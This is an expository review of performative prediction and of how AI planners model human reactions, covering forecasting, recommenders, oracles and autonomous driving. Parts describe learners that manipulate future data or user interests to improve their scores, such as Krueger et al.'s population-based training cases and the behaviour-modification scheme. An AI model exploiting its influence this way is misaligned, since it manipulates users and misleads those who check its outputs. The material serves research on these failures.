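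The forecast a system learns therefore depends on how its designers compute the training signal. Most training adjusts a model's parameters in whichever direction reduces its error. If the calculation treats p as fixed, the slope of the petition forecaster's error is 2(q − p), or q − 0.6, and training stops at 0.6. If the calculation includes the effect of q on p, the slope is −0.1 everywhere, and training pushes the forecast up to 1.0. Excluding that effect from the calculation is called a stop-gradient, and *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* connects its result with performative stability. A stop-gradient removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the forecast still influences p.

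According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), stable models are much easier to find and verify than optimal ones. One can check a model's stability using only the data it produces, but checking its optimality means comparing it with every other possible model on the data each would produce, which requires knowing the whole distribution map. In the basic theory, people also react to each model as if it were the first anyone had deployed, though some extensions relax this assumption.

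Kehrenberg and colleagues regard the optimum as typically the more desirable target because it has the lowest possible loss, but this is right only when the loss measures what the designers want. In Perdomo's example with the jump at 0.5, the calibrated forecaster hovers around 0.5 and has a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible, while one that always announces 0 or always announces 1 has an error of only 0.01. But announcing 0 makes the event almost impossible, and announcing 1 makes it almost certain. Both forecasts get the same accuracy score, even if the event is one the designers want, such as a graduation, or one they want to prevent, such as a bankruptcy.

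Schools that predict which students will fail to graduate want those predictions to be wrong, because the point is to help the students in time. Yet each student rescued this way would count as an error in an accuracy score. Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute about how to treat performativity, the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. On an "appraisal" view, this effect can be good. On a "mitigation" view, modellers should predict people's responses and adjust the model to counteract them. The philosopher Khosrowi, who drew this distinction, finds neither view satisfactory, because the first lets values shape models in ways that may undermine their credibility and the second may give up real benefits. The school example suggests using a model to predict what will happen under each possible intervention, and deciding separately and explicitly which result to aim for.

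### Learners that exploit influence without being told of it

The forecaster that announced 1.0 had a formula for its own influence. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike asked whether learning systems would exploit their influence when nobody had described it to them. They built "unit tests", tiny tasks in which a system can score well either in the intended way or by changing the future data.

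In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed, because they adjusted their predictions only to reduce the present error. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. A learner that happens to predict 0.6 for the first number may have an easier second target by the time of the next comparison. If it then scores well enough, the procedure copies it and so spreads the false prediction.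 This can happen without any learner representing the connection between the false prediction and the easier target. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to count only the present reward, so an agent passes by defecting. Population-based training again often produced failures. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action and does not need a population. In three of five Q-learning runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last move, it usually cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, and defected after defecting,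 which loses half a point. Its reward estimate for cooperating could therefore be as high as its estimate for defecting. Setting a short horizon does not by itself ensure that a learner ignores the later effects of its actions.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where reading about a topic increased a user's interest in it, and users visited less often if the site served their interests poorly. Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones. They also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of user types visiting the site faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but less below it. The simulation shows that a change in the training procedure can increase how much users drift even when accuracy stays the same.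 It doesn't show how far real readers would drift, because the simulated users were built to change whatever the recommender did.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners among several copies of the environment, so that when a learner makes its environment easier, a rival inherits the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and a comparison after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping was not effective on the simulated news site. It also requires that the copies not affect one another, which would be hard to arrange with groups of real readers who share news.

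### Changing behaviour to match a prediction

A company can also exploit the same effect deliberately. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe how a platform can predict what its users will do and then push them towards the prediction before anyone checks it.

In their fictitious scenario, a platform wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurance company. It predicts how much each driver in a sample will use its app while driving in seven days' time and shares the predictions with the insurer. During the week, a reinforcement learning system varies each driver's notifications to minimise the gap between prediction and behaviour, so drivers with high scores get more distractions. At the end of the week, the insurer compares the scores with the drivers' behaviour and finds them impressively accurate.

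Shmueli and Tafti split the expected squared error after such an intervention into three parts:

error = σ̃² + (CATE + bias)² + variance

For people of a given kind, the bias is their true average behaviour minus the model's average prediction. CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is how far the intervention shifts those people's behaviour on average. The variance reflects how much the model's predictions depend on the particular data it learned from. σ̃² is the scatter in people's behaviour that remains under the intervention.

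Suppose one type of driver uses the app 6 times an hour on average, the model predicts 10, and the scatter is 9. If there is enough training data to make the model's variance negligible, the error without any intervention is 9 + (6 − 10)² = 25. If notifications raise average use by 4, to 10, they cancel the bias and the error drops to 9. If they also make drivers more alike and cut the scatter to 4, the error drops to 4. The error falls even though the model has not improved and the drivers have become more dangerous.

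An insurer that then buys scores for drivers whom the platform is not pushing will get the error of 25. The insurer would struggle to discover the trick beforehand, because A/B tests, which randomly divide users into two groups and compare them, would spread the affected drivers over both groups and hide the effect. Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that any platform has done this, but they argue that it could happen by mistake if a data science team gave a system that interacts with users the goal of reducing prediction error.

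### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

If a forecaster's score depends on what people do after reading the forecast, it can improve the score by influencing them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to cut this link. Their "counterfactual oracle" is a question-answering system whose answer is, with some small probability, hidden from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people see the answer. The reward is

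R = I · S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. Since the system earns something only when nobody reads the answer, its best policy is to report what it expects to happen in that case. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts the point in causal terms: the world in which people read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence that world.

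A forecast that leaves out its own influence may be wrong once people read it. In the petition example, publishing the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 0.3 raises the true probability to 0.45. The expected squared error is then 0.27, the same as for the forecaster trained once on old data. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the company then made 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error went to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

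Sometimes the most useful forecast is one of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask a system about future risks want warnings that help them prevent what is predicted. It also describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model the system uses for planning, so no real answers have to be discarded. A forecast that ignores its own influence can also remain correct if publishing it has little effect on the outcome being predicted. For example, a system asked which of several companies will do best may name the right one even if its answer raises that company's profits, because the company would have come first anyway.

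The design also has practical requirements. The system learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it needs a hundred questions for each training example. When an answer is hidden, someone must still carry out whatever the question presupposes. For example, the system learns nothing from a question about whether a treatment works unless doctors try the treatment without seeing the answer. Nobody may put the same question to a second system after the first answer is hidden, because the first system could then predict how people would react to the second system's answer, and its forecast would no longer describe a world without influence. The scoring process must also be impossible to manipulate.

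Even when all this works, people who read the answer still react to it, and neither the system nor its score accounts for their reactions. That may be acceptable for a forecaster, whose answers can be kept secret, but a car cannot hide its manoeuvre from the driver behind. The car's closest equivalent to an unread forecast is the plan-independent forecast that kept the first merging car waiting.

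## How can an agent model a person as choosing a response to its plan?

To predict how people will react to an agent's plan, its designers can assume that people choose their actions to serve their own goals. For example, a driver who wants to get home quickly and safely will slow down for a merging car if the alternative is hitting it. Under this assumption, the encounter is a game in which each player's reward depends on what both do.

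### Why designers don't solve the whole game

From here on, a is the agent's plan and h is what the person does, each a whole sequence of actions over the planning horizon. The agent's total reward is Rₐ(a, h) and the person's is Rₕ(a, h).

The textbook solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Finding one is slow because, as Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) note in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, the computation grows exponentially with both the number of vehicles and the number of variables that describe them.

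A faster computer would not settle the matter, because many games have several equilibria. In this invented merge, each cell gives the car's reward first and the driver's second:

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −20, −20 | 10, 4 |
| Car waits | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |

If either the car or the driver goes while the other waits, neither gains by switching alone, so both of these outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each goes with probability 5/17, so both go at once about 9% of the time. The car can compute all three equilibria, but the calculation doesn't show which one the driver has in mind.

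A person may not have any equilibrium in mind when she responds to an agent's plan. Sadigh (2017) observes in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that people tend not to follow Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. Roboticists have therefore tried simpler assumptions about how people choose.

### The person as a collaborator

The easiest assumption is that the person wants exactly what the robot wants. The robot then looks for

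(a*, h*) = the pair of plans that maximises Rₐ(a, h),

as though it controlled both bodies, and carries out its own half. People soon depart from their half, because they want something slightly different, have another plan in mind or make mistakes. The robot can allow for this by computing a new joint plan from wherever the person's action has left them both.

Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people solved travelling-salesman puzzles with a virtual robot, trying to reach all the targets as quickly as possible. One version of the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and followed its half throughout. Another recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target. Teams finished significantly faster with this second version, and participants preferred it, especially at the beginning. A third version predicted which target the person was heading for and replanned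 before they got there, and it did better still. The robot's model of people was crude, but a wrong prediction in these puzzles wasted only a little time and the robot could soon correct it.

Sometimes the robot has no chance to correct a wrong guess. In the mug handover from the first section, it is too late to hold the mug differently once the person has taken it. For this task, Dragan's group kept the shared goal but assumed that people are short-sighted. At each moment t, the person does

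hₜ* = the action that maximises rₐ(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ),

where rₐ is the reward for that moment alone, here the person's comfort. The robot plans over the whole task, knowing that the person does not. Some invented discomfort scores show why this changes what the robot should do:

| How the robot holds the mug | Person's grip | On taking it | At the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle forward | Overhand | 1 | 8 | 9 |
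| Handle forward | Underhand | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Handle sideways | Overhand | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Handle sideways | Underhand | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A robot that assumes the person will collaborate perfectly holds the handle forward, expecting an underhand grip and a total of 4. But the person takes the mug overhand, because that is more comfortable at the time, and ends up with a total of 9. A robot that expects the person to choose short-sightedly holds the handle sideways, and the person ends up with a total of 5.

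### The person as a follower

Neither kind of collaborator is much use on the road, where other drivers have their own destinations. A perfect collaborator would brake hard whenever this gained the merging car more than the braking cost it. For driving, Sadigh and colleagues gave the person a separate reward and assumed that she takes the car's plan as given and does the best she can with it:

h*(a) = the h that maximises Rₕ(a, h)

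a* = the a that maximises Rₐ(a, h*(a))

This is a leader-follower game, with the car as leader. In the merge above, the car predicts that if it goes, the driver will wait, because she gets 4 by waiting and −20 by going. If it waits, she will go. The car gets 10 by going and 4 by waiting, so it goes. Assuming that the car leads removes the extra equilibria, leaving only the one that suits the car. If the driver assumed that she was the leader, she would also go, and both would get −20.

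The optimisation is nested, because the car has to solve the driver's problem in order to evaluate any plan of its own. With continuous steering and acceleration it can't try every plan, so it starts with one and improves it step by step, following the slope of its reward:

dRₐ/da = ∂Rₐ/∂a + (∂Rₐ/∂h)(dh*/da)

The first term is the car's gain from a small change of plan if the driver does nothing different. The second is its gain from her reaction. Sadigh obtains her reaction, dh*/da, by implicit differentiation. When the driver is doing the best she can, the slope of her reward is zero. If the car changes its plan slightly, she must adjust just enough to bring that slope back to zero, and the car can calculate this adjustment without solving her whole problem again.

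Suppose the car noses a metres into the driver's lane, and she chooses a speed of h metres per second. Her reward is −(h − 14)² − 4ah, so she likes to drive at 14 but minds speed more the further in the car is. The slope of her reward is −2(h − 14) − 4a, which is zero when h = 14 − 2a, so she slows by 2 metres per second for every metre the car moves in. The car's reward is (14 − h) − 2a², so it gains when she slows and loses by straying from its lane. If her speed is held fixed, the slope of the car's reward is −4a, and the car stays in its lane. Her reaction adds (−1)(−2) = 2, which is the effect of her speed on the car's reward times the effect of the car's position on her speed. The full slope is then 2 − 4a, so the car noses in by half a metre and predicts that she will slow to 13. Dropping the reaction term has the same effect as the stop-gradient had on the petition forecaster. The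 car's position still affects her speed, but the car has no incentive to move in order to change it.

In simulation, this planner merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other car would go first. Sadigh and colleagues had programmed some of these aims but none of the manoeuvres. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that Sadigh and colleagues' reward for the car included a term that rose as the human driver slowed down.

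The team also ran a study with people in a driving simulator. According to Dragan, participants' driving earned the car significantly more reward when it planned with the best-response model than when it treated them as obstacles. This is evidence that real people react roughly as the planner needs. But the comparison was based on the car's reward, so we can't conclude from it whether the participants were content to be slowed down.

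The planner also scales poorly to many vehicles. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) extended this line of work to streams of traffic, but the nested optimisation took so much computation with several people that the paper paired each autonomous car with a single human driver.

### Learning what the person wants

All this presupposes that the car knows Rₕ. Designers usually estimate it from examples of people driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. They first list features that a driver might care about, such as speed, heading, and distance from the lane boundaries and other cars. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights w are what the method has to find. It assumes that people are more likely to drive in ways that earn them more reward:

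P(h | a, w) = exp(Rₕ(a, h)) / ∫ exp(Rₕ(a, h′)) dh′

The designers then choose the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. Suppose drivers at one spot either brake and lose one unit of speed, or keep their speed and end up one unit too close to another car. If 73% of them brake, the formula fits best when the weight on closeness is about 1 greater than the weight on lost speed, since e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73.

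Sadigh and her collaborators collected their examples in a driving simulator. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later applied the same principle to recordings of real highway traffic and studied how much it helps to simulate the reactions of surrounding vehicles during learning.

The weights can only describe trade-offs between features the designers listed. The examples may also be unrepresentative if people know a robot is learning from them. Dragan compares such people to a gymnastics coach, who simplifies and exaggerates a movement to teach it but would perform it differently in competition.

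### Does the person take the plan as given?

As the follower, the driver must know the car's plan before she can respond to it. Fisac and colleagues object that she would have to see, or predict exactly, what the car will do over the next few seconds, which is realistic only for very short plans. The model also leaves out her attempts to influence the car, such as speeding up to close the gap so that the car gives up.

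Their own planner works at two levels. The upper level is a game lasting 5 seconds, in steps of half a second, with simplified physics. At each step the driver sees what the car is doing now but not what it will do later, and she takes into account how the car will react to her. The planner solves this game backwards. It works out the best action for the last step in every possible situation, uses the results to find the best action for the step before, and so on. This produces a table of values V(s), which give the reward the car can expect from each situation s. The lower level plans exact steering and acceleration, with realistic physics, for the next half-second only. It maximises

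(reward over the next half-second) + V(situation at the end of it).

The car therefore assumes the driver knows only the next half-second of its plan, which she can more or less see, but it still accounts for the longer contest between them.

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane road. In one scenario, the car started behind a human-driven vehicle in the next lane and had to pass it and merge in front. It managed this with both levels of the planner, but with the lower level alone it passed and never merged. In another scenario, the two vehicles started in the same lane. The car accelerated, braked and stayed behind when it used only the lower level, and overtook when it used the full planner.

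Fisac and colleagues tested whether the full planner did better only because it looked further ahead. They gave the lower level a horizon of 2 seconds and several different starting plans, which made it too slow for real driving, but it still failed to overtake. When a driver drove at a steady 24 metres per second, this planner kept predicting that she would speed up out of its way, and then had to brake abruptly. The researchers attributed this to the assumption that she knows what the car will do and adapts in advance.

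They had also left the driver's reaction, the second term in the slope equation, out of the lower level. When they put it back, the car tried to merge before it had passed the other vehicle, and the two collided. Because of this term, the car had predicted that the driver would make room, but she did not do so in time. This result counts seriously against the pure follower model, although the drivers in these tests were simulated too.

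A better model of the driver did not make the car more considerate, because its reward favoured being in front and going slightly faster than she did. In the overtaking scenario, the car with the most detailed version of the planner first tailgated her because it predicted that she would change lanes to let it pass. It went around her only if she stayed in her lane. Fisac and colleagues stress that this behaviour depends on the objective, and that designers can add terms for other people's comfort and safety.

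### People who choose imperfectly

A best-response model predicts a single reaction, but real drivers in the same situation do different things. The *noisily rational* model, the most popular in robotics, turns rewards into probabilities:

P(h) = exp(β Rₕ(h)) / Σ exp(β Rₕ(h′)), summed over every action h′ open to the person

The formula for learning weights was a special case in which β, the rationality coefficient, equals 1. If one action is worth 2 and another 1, a person picks the better one 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1, and 95% when β = 3.

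An agent can also lower β to account for doubts about its model. The upper level of Fisac and colleagues' planner used this formula. With β = 1 its car overtook, and with β below 0.3 it stayed behind, because an unpredictable driver made a collision more likely.

No value of β makes the model predict that most people will choose the worse option. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which most people did. The researchers asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The questions varied the chance of the light turning red (5% or 95%), how much participants knew about that chance, and whether they had 8 seconds to answer or as long as they liked. In every condition, more participants chose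 to stop than to accelerate, even when the light seldom turned red and stopping was the worse choice.

Kwon and colleagues explain this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people misjudge both rewards and probabilities. It shrinks differences between large amounts, can give losses more weight than gains, and replaces each probability p with

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

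where γ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ for gains and losses. If γ is 0.69 for both, a 5% chance of a ticket counts as about 12% once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the late fine is $40. Accelerating really costs $25 on average, so the noisily rational model predicts that most people will accelerate. To someone who overweights the small risk, accelerating feels like a loss of $58, and this *risk-aware* model predicts that most people will stop.

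The participants who stopped may simply have disliked running red lights for reasons unrelated to the ticket, in which case the modelled reward was wrong and their judgement of risk was fine. The data fit both explanations, but the two could predict different behaviour elsewhere, for instance where the risk involves no offence. Kwon and colleagues found the risk-aware model useful in a second task, in which a robot arm and a person stacked cups together. With this model, the arm predicted that people would make safe but suboptimal choices and kept out of their way. Participants finished sooner with it than with the noisily rational version, and preferred it. Kwon and colleagues also found that people are most likely to choose the worse option when the expected rewards are close, so a designer can often do without the risk-aware model.

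### Probing for a hidden type

Drivers also differ from one another, and a reward learned from many people may fit none of them well. An agent can keep a belief b(k), the probability that this person is of type k, and update it after each reaction:

b′(k) ∝ b(k) · P(h | a, k)

How much an autonomous car learns about a human driver depends on what the car does. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both types drive on and the car learns nothing. If it edges towards her lane, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises from 50% to 90%, and if she drives on, it falls to 10%. Either way, the car's uncertainty drops from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits.

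Dragan describes a planner that seeks out such information by maximising

Rₐ(a, h*(a)) + λ [H(b) − E H(b′)],

where H measures uncertainty, E is the average over the reactions the person might have, and λ sets how much reward the car will give up to learn more. The planner came up with probing actions by itself, such as nudging towards a lane or inching into an intersection. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that this identified drivers' types significantly better than passive observation did.

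*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) shows in simulation why watching a driver may not be enough to learn what she wants. A driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second was following an autonomous car that was moving at 20. The car considered 30 possible values for her desired speed. After 50 seconds, a car that only watched estimated 19.86, because she was driving no faster than the car in front allowed. A car that spent half its time probing estimated 23.56. It could then use its estimate to influence her. If her desired speed was above a cutoff, the car would slow down in front of her near a wide gap in the faster lane, so that she moved over.

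A probe is only as reliable as the agent's model of how people respond. In the example with two types, an attentive driver who refuses to give way looks exactly like a distracted one, so the car wrongly becomes 90% sure that she is distracted. The person also bears part of the burden of the experiment, because she has to brake.

### Do drivers maximise utility?

The follower, noisily rational and risk-aware models all represent the person as trying to maximise something. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) argue instead that drivers in a merge make a plan and keep to it until the situation feels too risky, rather than continually looking for the best response.

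They used data from nine pairs of people in a driving simulator with a view from above. Each pair drove on a collision course towards a point where two roads joined. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, neither had right of way, and they could communicate only through the movement of their vehicles. They were asked to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash. Each pair drove 11 starting situations 10 times each, for 990 trials in all.

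Human drivers held one acceleration for a while and then switched to another instead of adjusting their speed smoothly, which suggests that they made decisions at separate moments. In Siebinga and colleagues' model, each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other vehicle will be, and updates that belief by watching how the vehicle moves. The driver makes a new plan if the estimated risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold, and returns to normal driving if the risk stays low for long enough. The model reproduced the pattern of switches and the differences between drivers, some of whom hardly ever gave way. The simulated drivers crashed in 29 trials and the human drivers in 28.

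The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Siebinga and colleagues set each driver's thresholds using the same trials they then used to test the model. In a few trials, a simulated driver also reversed its decision and stopped completely, which no participant did. The simulated drivers still maximise, since they choose the plan with the best mix of comfort and speed. The model differs from the follower model mainly in when drivers make that choice.

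That difference matters to a car that plans around their reactions. Suppose the driver in the earlier example holds her speed at 14 until the car is 0.8 metres into her lane, then brakes sharply. A car with the smooth model moves half a metre into her lane, predicts that she will slow to 13, and detects no reaction. It might infer that she is distracted. A car with an accurate model of her reactions would also go wrong if it followed only the slope of its reward. Near the car's own lane, the slope of her reaction is zero, so the car would never discover that moving further in would make her brake.

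Siebinga and colleagues also argue that drivers in a merge influence each other, because each reads the other's movements and signals with their own. Fisac and colleagues' game includes some of this mutual influence within a single encounter. Neither model covers what people learn about a robot over many encounters.

### How accurate must the model be?

None of these models is accurate about people in general, but a robot may not need one that is. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue that a human model needs to be accurate only about the aspects of behaviour that decide whether the interaction succeeds. For example, a robot that helps someone make tea needs to model how the person interprets its movements, but not how they move their arms, because they will arrange their own cups. A robot that hands someone dishes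 does need to model their arm movements.

For example, the merging car from the first section should nudge only if the probability that the driver will yield is above 2/3. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.95 is badly wrong but does no harm, because the car should nudge either way. A forecast of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.6 is nearly right, but it makes the car nudge when it should wait. Wrongly nudging is also the more serious mistake, because it can lose 20, while wrongly waiting gives up at most 10.

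The harm a poor model does also depends on the setting. Markkula and Dogar distinguish what a person would prefer to do from what she can do. If a household robot predicts people's movements poorly, they may have to step around it, which is annoying, and its designers will have to try again. If a car predicts them poorly, it may leave someone with no safe option. Even a simple task like following another car on the highway calls for some care. A model of typical drivers is good enough for most purposes, but a car that relies on it will not drive defensively enough if the model leaves out people who react late or brake too hard.

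Designers can also look directly for dangerous errors in the model. Sadigh describes a method that searches for human behaviour that is within a set distance of the learned model but would still cause a collision with a car using a given planner. If the search finds any, the model is not accurate enough for that planner. To set this distance, researchers question individual people about specially generated scenarios and measure how far each person departs from the model.

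For a new task, Markkula and Dogar suggest starting from how people already interact with each other, and asking how far some aspect of their behaviour can be simplified before the outcome changes. They have no objection in principle to models learned from data, and expect them to be important in automated driving. But such a model does not show which aspects of behaviour matter most, so its designers must find that out separately before they can tell whether the model has captured them.

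## Can an agent learn human responses from recorded behaviour?

The models in the last section all start from an assumption about how people choose. Developers of self-driving cars have years of recorded traffic, so they can also train a neural network directly on the recordings to predict what drivers do after another car merges, brakes or turns. But the people in those recordings chose when to merge, and the recordings may not include their reasons.

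### Predicting one driver from another's future

*PiP* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2020) was an early version of this idea. Its network predicted the paths of surrounding vehicles from all the vehicles' past motion and the self-driving car's planned path. A planner could give it several candidate plans, such as merging aggressively or mildly, and compare the forecasts. In training, however, the "plan" was always the path the recorded vehicle had actually driven.

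*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) scaled this up. A *conditional prediction* forecasts what people will do given that a vehicle is observed to follow a certain path. The network takes as input the recent movements of nearby road users, the lanes, the traffic lights and the future path of one vehicle, called the query. For each of up to 20 other vehicles, it predicts a set of possible paths over the next 15 seconds, with a probability for each.

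In each of 19 million scenes, the training procedure picked a random vehicle as the query and trained the network to assign the highest possible probability to the other vehicles' recorded paths. The network received the query vehicle's actual future path in 95% of cases and no future path in the rest, so it could forecast traffic with or without knowing one vehicle's path.

Comparing the two forecasts gives a measure of how much one vehicle's path reveals about another's. For a query path a and another driver's path h, it is

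D(a) = Σ P(h | a) log [P(h | a) / P(h)], summed over the possible paths h.

The "interactivity score" of a pair of vehicles is the average of D(a) over the paths the query vehicle might take, which is called mutual information. Suppose one car brakes half the time, and the car behind brakes in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others. The score is then 0.53 bits out of a maximum of 1.

Including the query vehicle's future as an input reduced the average forecast error by about 10% on Tolstaya and colleagues' own data and by about 1% on Argoverse, a public data set. The score also helped identify which vehicles mattered to a self-driving car. When given up to four other vehicles, the network predicted the car's path more accurately from the highest-scoring ones than from the nearest.

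The score doesn't measure influence, though. It is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which driver is reacting to the other. It can also be high when neither driver affects the other. Tolstaya and colleagues show two cars slowing down side by side because a traffic light has changed, and acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish this from one car reacting to the other. A planner that relied on the model might therefore predict that braking would slow the car beside it. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest first checking whether a vehicle would be likely to take the queried path in that situation.

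### Observing a merge and making one

Hidden causes can mislead a planner even when one driver really does react to another. The merging car from the first section gains 10 if it gets in and loses 20 if it must abort, so it should try only if the other driver will yield with probability above 2/3. Suppose half the drivers on a road are courteous and yield with probability 0.95, and half are hurried and yield with probability 0.25. A car that merges in front of whoever happens to be there succeeds with probability

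0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.6.

Each attempt is worth 30 × 0.6 − 20 = −2, so the car should wait.

Its developers have recordings of 2,000 encounters on this road, 1,000 with each type of driver. The people who wanted to merge could often recognise a courteous driver by a nod or a wave that the sensors missed. They tried to merge in front of 900 courteous drivers, of whom 855 yielded, and 100 hurried ones, of whom 25 yielded. In total, 880 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. A network trained on these recordings predicts that an attempt will succeed with probability 0.88, which would make an attempt worth +6.4.

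The network describes the recordings correctly, and more recordings of the same kind would only confirm the figure. But 0.88 is how often drivers yielded to people who had chosen to merge. The car needs an *interventional prediction*, a forecast of what people will do if it is made to follow a certain plan, whatever would normally have led to that plan. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with k for the driver's type, the two are

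P(yields | merge) = Σ P(yields | merge, k) P(k | merge)

P(yields | do(merge)) = Σ P(yields | merge, k) P(k)

Each type of driver reacts the same way in both lines. The conditional prediction weights the types 90 to 10, as they occur among recorded merges, while the interventional prediction weights them 50 to 50, as they occur on the road. The driver's type is a *confounder* because it affects both whether somebody merges and whether the merge succeeds.

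The 0.88 figure would be right for a car that chose when to merge as well as the recorded drivers did, so better sensors could also solve the problem. A car that could recognise every courteous driver and merge only in front of them would gain 8.5 per attempt. Without such sensors, the car will merge far too readily. It will get evidence of its mistake, which the cautious car that never nudges will not, but only by cutting in front of drivers who do not give way.

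### Forecasts made with hindsight

A conditional prediction can be overconfident even if drivers have no hidden types. The network receives the car's whole future path at once, and the later part of a recorded path is partly a reaction to the other driver. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) illustrates this with a robot car that plans to enter a roundabout aggressively, although a human driver already on it has right of way. The conditional model in this example predicts that the human will certainly yield, while the true probability is 0.7.

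The gap arises because a recorded driver will brake if she starts to enter and finds that the other car isn't slowing. Her path then no longer matches the aggressive plan, so the only paths that match it are those where the other driver yielded. The model therefore predicts the other driver's behaviour as though he had been told the plan in advance.

Let hₜ and aₜ be the moves of the person and the car at step t, and let "past" stand for everything both have done before that step. In recorded traffic, where each driver reacts to the other,

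P(h, a) = Π P(hₜ | past) · P(aₜ | past), multiplied over all the steps.

If the car follows its plan whatever the person does, only the person's reactions remain uncertain:

P(h | do(a)) = Π P(hₜ | past)

Tang and colleagues draw this as a diagram of causes and delete the arrows that lead into the robot's states. The conditional prediction keeps the extra factor:

P(h | a) = Π P(hₜ | past) · P(aₜ | past) / P(a)

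It therefore favours reactions that would have let a human driver carry on with the plan. In the roundabout, suppose recorded drivers always carry on if the other car yields and never carry on otherwise. The probability that the other car yields, given that the driver carries on, is then 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 1. If one in ten drivers carried on even when the other car didn't yield, it would be 0.96.

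Tang and colleagues also simulated two cars heading for the same point, each 15 metres from it. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally have yielded. Instead it accelerated hard to 10 metres per second. The conditional prediction was that the human driver would always yield and the cars would never collide. In 10,000 simulated runs, the driver sometimes did not yield, and when the driver did, the car began to slow much later than predicted.

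### A test for hindsight

The true interventional distribution is unknown for real recordings, so Tang and colleagues looked for signs of hindsight. People cannot react to what the car has not done yet, which means the last part of its plan should not help to predict their first moves.

They tested Trajectron++, a network that predicts the next 6 seconds of traffic, on a public data set called nuScenes. They split the car's path into three segments of 2 seconds and measured how much each segment improved the forecast for the first 2 seconds. The improvement depends on which other segments the network already has, so they used Shapley values, which average over every combination:

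φ = ⅓ (gain with neither of the others) + ⅙ (gain with one) + ⅙ (gain with the other one) + ⅓ (gain with both)

When they withheld a segment, they replaced it with guesses from a separate network. The table gives the results for the predicted position at the end of the first 2 seconds.

| Network | Plan, seconds 0–2 | Seconds 2–4 | Seconds 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0332 | 0.0117 | 0.0109 |
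| Without the shortcut | 0.0156 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

In the original network, about 40% of the total improvement came from future parts of the plan, because one component summarised the whole path and used that summary from the first step onwards. Once the researchers blocked this shortcut, the future parts contributed almost nothing. The average contributions are small and vary widely between scenes, and Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter only in highly interactive traffic, which is a small share of all traffic.

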